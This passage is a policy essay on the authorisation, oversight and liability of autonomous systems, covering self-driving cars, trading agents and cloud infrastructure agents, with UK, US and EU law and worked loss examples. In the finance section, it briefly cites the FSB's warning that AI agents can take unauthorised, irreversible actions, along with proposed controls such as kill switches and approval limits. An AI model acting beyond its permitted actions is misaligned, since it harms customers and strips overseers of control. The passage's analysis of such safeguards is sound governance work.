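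Road crews need their own comparison. Waymo publishes separate rates for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, all far below the benchmark, but none for people who work on the road.

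## Who authorises the system and who pays for its errors

Technical safeguards make errors rarer and smaller, but they don't determine who may accept the remaining risk on other people's behalf, or who pays for the harm. Even a low injury rate among road workers wouldn't show that a company had any right to expose them to its self-driving cars.

Full autonomy is easiest to defend when a firm trades with its own capital, because most of the loss falls on shareholders who chose to invest. A cloud provider's customers have at least signed a contract, though the patients of a hospital that uses the service haven't. Cyclists who share the road with autonomous vehicles haven't been asked to accept the risk.

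Human drivers, like robotaxi companies, put cyclists at risk without asking them. People tolerate this from drivers partly because the risk is mutual, since most adults who face danger from other people's cars also drive or benefit from someone who does. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that a person who imposes a risk on others without facing a similar one in return owes compensation for the harm, even if they took reasonable care. A robotaxi company fits this description well, because it earns the fares while cyclists pose no similar danger to its shareholders.

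Fewer injuries overall don't fully answer the objection. Suppose robotaxis cut a city's serious road injuries from 100 a year to 40, but injuries among road workers rise from two to five. Although the city is much safer, the road workers have a legitimate complaint. Individual consent is impossible on a public road, so the best substitute is probably a public authority that can refuse or withdraw permission, assesses the risk to each exposed group separately, and ensures that injured people are compensated.

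### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has legislated for much of this before driverless cars arrive in numbers. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a minister, the Secretary of State for Transport, decides whether a vehicle passes a "self-driving test". It must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or watches the road ready to step in. The scheme works as follows:

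1. The minister assesses the vehicle for particular locations and circumstances and lists them in the authorisation. This list is the vehicle's operating domain.
2. One company becomes the *authorised self-driving entity*, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard of the test. It must have a good reputation and sound finances.
3. If nobody on board has to be ready to drive, regulations can also require a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems during the journey.
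4. The minister can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, and can suspend it on suspicion while investigating.

The fourth step allows the minister to act because of a single car in a closed lane, long before injury statistics show a problem. It doesn't oblige the minister to act, so its effect depends largely on how willing governments are to use it against a popular service.

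The Act also gives the *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who may have to take over, immunity for driving offences. The law firm SHMA's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, explains that the authorised company is primarily responsible for these offences. This is fair, because the person has been told they needn't watch the road. The immunity has exceptions and doesn't cover duties such as insuring the car.

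The safety principles behind the test must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's consultation on those principles, *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026), proposed equal safety as the standard. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that setting one would depart from a planned United Nations regulation and delay the safety benefits. Some earlier respondents thought the standard too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk. Participants in public workshops accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than that of the average driver.

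The department cites Waymo's crash record, which is good evidence for comparing its cars with the average driver. It can't directly show that a car meets the legal standard, because nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers. British agencies have therefore developed a list of competent driving behaviours, drawing on how examiners assess people. This approach is sensible but incomplete, because an examiner can pass a person after a short drive only on the assumption that people who handle junctions well usually also know not to drive on with someone under the car. That assumption may not hold for software, and Cruise's did drive on in that situation.

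Most of this scheme wasn't yet in force in late 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, and the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* give the timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 15, 2026 | Permits for driverless passenger services become available |
| September 9, 2026 | Consultation on the safety principles closes |
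| January 7, 2027 | Companies may no longer market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless it is officially listed or authorised |
| During 2027 | Government aims to implement the full Act |

Passenger permits require consent from local authorities or transport bodies, which gives residents an indirect say. In October, the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considered criteria for that consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and how the cars deal with emergency services. Nobody had used the new permits by September, though. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars Wayve supplies to Uber run under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver.

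### Recalls and permits in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the British test. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags rather than how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate a defect afterwards and order a recall. States decide who may operate on their roads, and some demand much more than others.

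The two powers complement each other. A recall covers every affected car in the country, but it depends on identifying a safety defect, and a company can comply by issuing a software update that later proves inadequate. A state can act on conduct before anyone has identified the fault, as California did with its freeway ban, but its order applies only within the state. Neither power requires a federal official to conclude beforehand that the car drives well enough.

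Congress could change this division. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, proposed requiring companies to prepare a safety case for their driving systems and limiting the rules that states can make. The safety case requirement would be an improvement, but it would not justify weakening state powers unless the federal regulator could restrict a fleet as quickly and narrowly as California did.

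### Rules and advice for trading agents

Three international or British bodies published documents on AI in finance between May and July 2026, but none created a binding rule for trading agents.

| Document | Status | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| IOSCO toolkit, May 2026 | Advice | Securities regulators |
| FSB sound practices, June 2026 | Advice, in draft | Banks, brokers, insurers and other financial firms |
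| Mills Review, July 2026 | Recommendations | The Financial Conduct Authority's board |
| Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime | Binding | Financial firms authorised in the UK |
| Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 | Binding | Brokers with market access in the US; algorithmic trading firms in the EU |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) draft has the most practical advice on agents. The FSB warns that agents can take unauthorised actions that people can't reverse, and that real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as their use grows. It suggests that firms give each agent its own identity, list the actions it may never take, and require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. Firms might also keep agents away from payment systems and have a kill switch. The FSB adds that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

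These are much the same controls that the incidents in trading and infrastructure show are needed, but firms don't have to adopt them. The FSB (2026) says it doesn't intend them as an international standard and didn't develop them for the recent risks from frontier models. It planned a final version for October. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless expects the practices to influence supervisors. That expectation isn't a rule, but a firm that ignored the practices would have trouble explaining why after an accident.

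The *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), gives securities regulators questions to ask firms and indicators to track. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the toolkit covers AI agents as well as older systems, and its detailed tools concern governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping. In an IOSCO survey of its member regulators, only a few said they monitor markets in real time, and most don't use AI in their monitoring. This is a serious gap because no single broker can see a market-wide rush by agents.

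The third document is *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), written for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It concludes that existing rules remain sound but will come under strain as agents act more independently. The Consumer Duty already requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for parts of the business. Both still apply when a firm blames its model for an error.

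Mills warns that a customer who switches on an agent once may not have meaningfully agreed to the thousands of small decisions it makes over the following year, and may lose money before noticing. He envisages permissions that customers grant in advance, with limits, and can revoke. Some brokers already offer something similar. Chmiel describes, for example, an eToro feature that confines a customer's agent to a sub-account with a set budget. A capped budget makes consent more meaningful because customers know the most they can lose, even if they can't follow the trades.

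The rules leave a gap around general-purpose chatbots. A company that provides one may influence a customer's investments without carrying out an activity that requires FCA authorisation, and the usual routes to compensation then don't apply. About 26% of British consumers trust such tools for financial advice, and Chmiel reports that only around two in five users correctly identify their protections. Mills recommends that the FCA review this boundary within three to six months. Mills's review also leaves out wholesale markets, as JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* notes, so it contains little about the professional programs that trade most shares.

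### Critical infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, a binding law passed in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a *safety component* in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives the examples of systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Software meant only for cybersecurity doesn't count as a safety component.

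The Act's definition of a safety component depends mainly on the software's purpose, so it can miss very powerful agents. A program that shuts down overheating equipment to prevent a fire is probably a safety component. An agent that restarts servers and edits databases to keep a booking service online probably isn't, although it could do far more damage. The boundary is uncertain because the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property.

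The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical records, build in automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Oversight includes being able to intervene or stop the system, but the Act doesn't require a person to approve each action, so it is compatible with bounded full autonomy.

Makers must also report serious incidents, within two days if there is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude many damaging outages. AWS restored its services after its October 2025 failure, so a company in the same position might argue that the disruption was reversible, even if it had harmed people who needed the services that day.

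Under the Act as passed, these high-risk duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Operators should therefore check the amended text before relying on the original date. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, but they don't cover repair agents.

The AI Act mostly regulates what companies do before an accident. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale in the EU after December 9, 2026. Someone injured by defective software won't have to prove that its maker was careless. They can also claim for damaged personal property or data. A business that only loses revenue can't claim under the directive and has to rely on its contract.

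### What a cloud contract pays

Under a standard cloud contract, the provider promises a minimum uptime each month and refunds part of the bill if it falls short. The contract usually excludes liability for lost profits and caps other claims, often at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Compensation therefore depends on the customer's bill and hardly at all on the harm the failure causes.

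A reasonable argument for liability caps is that a provider can't know whether a $200 server is running a hobby website or a hospital's systems, and unlimited liability would raise everyone's prices. But a cap weakens the provider's incentive to prevent errors, since most of the loss falls on others. A provider that replaces its engineers with an autonomous agent keeps the savings, while its customers bear much of the added risk.

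When ordinary software fails, a customer's losses can far exceed the vendor's liability under the contract. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at around $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. Courts sometimes set such caps aside for gross negligence. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim on that basis, though few smaller customers could afford to do the same.

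### Insurance, reserves and incident reports

Insurance, reserves and incident reports are the financial part of mitigation infrastructure. Insurance can also prevent accidents if insurers charge companies with good safeguards less or refuse to cover companies without them.

Insurance works best when errors are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI agent. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and if it holds $20 million it will run short less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but very few insurers could hold enough capital to pay.

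Insurers limit or exclude coverage for such risks. Parametrix, an analytics and insurance company, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A company that relies on insurance as a safeguard should therefore check the exclusions, particularly for failures that affect many customers at once.

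*Capital reserves* are money a company sets aside for losses it can't insure. The reserve has to match the worst permitted loss rather than the average loss. For the infrastructure agent in the expected-loss model, the company would need the whole $500,000 from the start, because the rare error might happen in the first week, and would have to keep it in an account the agent can't access.

A reserve fails when the company has underestimated the worst case. Knight Capital met its regulatory capital requirements before August 1, 2012, and still needed a $400 million rescue within days. Its existing shareholders lost most of their stake.

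Incident reports help other companies avoid the same error and help insurers estimate its cost. Missing data make them less useful for both purposes, as with the American crash reports that lack mileage. Data are also needed to determine who pays. If nobody can establish whether the software or a person was driving, the injured party may spend years arguing with two insurers. Britain's Act requires that, where a vehicle has several automated features, it must be possible to tell which one, if any, was on at a given moment. It also allows the government to make companies share information with insurers. Trading and infrastructure have no comparable public record for LLM agents, so insurers have little evidence for setting premiums.

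### Who pays for a misplaced decimal point

Suppose the same mistake, a decimal point in the wrong place, gets into a system in each domain. (The amounts are invented.)

**Trading.** A customer's agent is meant to buy $500 of a company's shares but buys $5,000. The price falls by 20% before the customer notices, so the loss is $1,000 instead of $100. If the customer connected their own agent, they almost certainly bear the loss, because the broker carried out a valid order. If the broker's own agent made the error, the customer has a much better claim against the broker. The person who sold the shares owes nothing in either case. If a firm made the same mistake with its own capital, its shareholders would bear the loss.

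**Infrastructure.** A cloud provider's agent should keep 20 servers running for a booking service but keeps only two. The service is down for 14 hours, and a chain of clinics that pays the provider $2,000 a month loses $60,000 in appointments. Under the contract, the provider refunds a quarter of the monthly bill, or $500. Even if the clinics prove a breach and the contract lets them claim lost revenue, a cap of twelve months' fees limits them to $24,000. They lose at least $36,000 unless they have insurance. Patients who missed appointments have no contract with the provider and will probably receive nothing.

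A self-driving car's software measures a cyclist's distance as 30 metres when it is 3, and the car hits her. Her treatment and lost earnings come to £200,000. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) treats the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 as one of the two pillars of Britain's law on self-driving vehicles. The Act makes the car's insurer pay if an officially recognised self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The cyclist still has to show that the car caused the accident, but she doesn't have to identify the software error.

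This is the best arrangement of the three for someone who never agreed to the risk, because it leaves the technical dispute to two companies that can afford it. It doesn't yet help anyone hit by one of Wayve's cars in London, where a human driver is still in charge and ordinary motor insurance applies.

An American cyclist would usually have to prove negligence or a defect, and the company would hold most of the evidence. But companies facing bad publicity often settle. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its car dragged in San Francisco. California requires driverless-car companies to show they can pay $5 million in damages, so a smaller company with only the minimum cover might not have been able to pay her in full.
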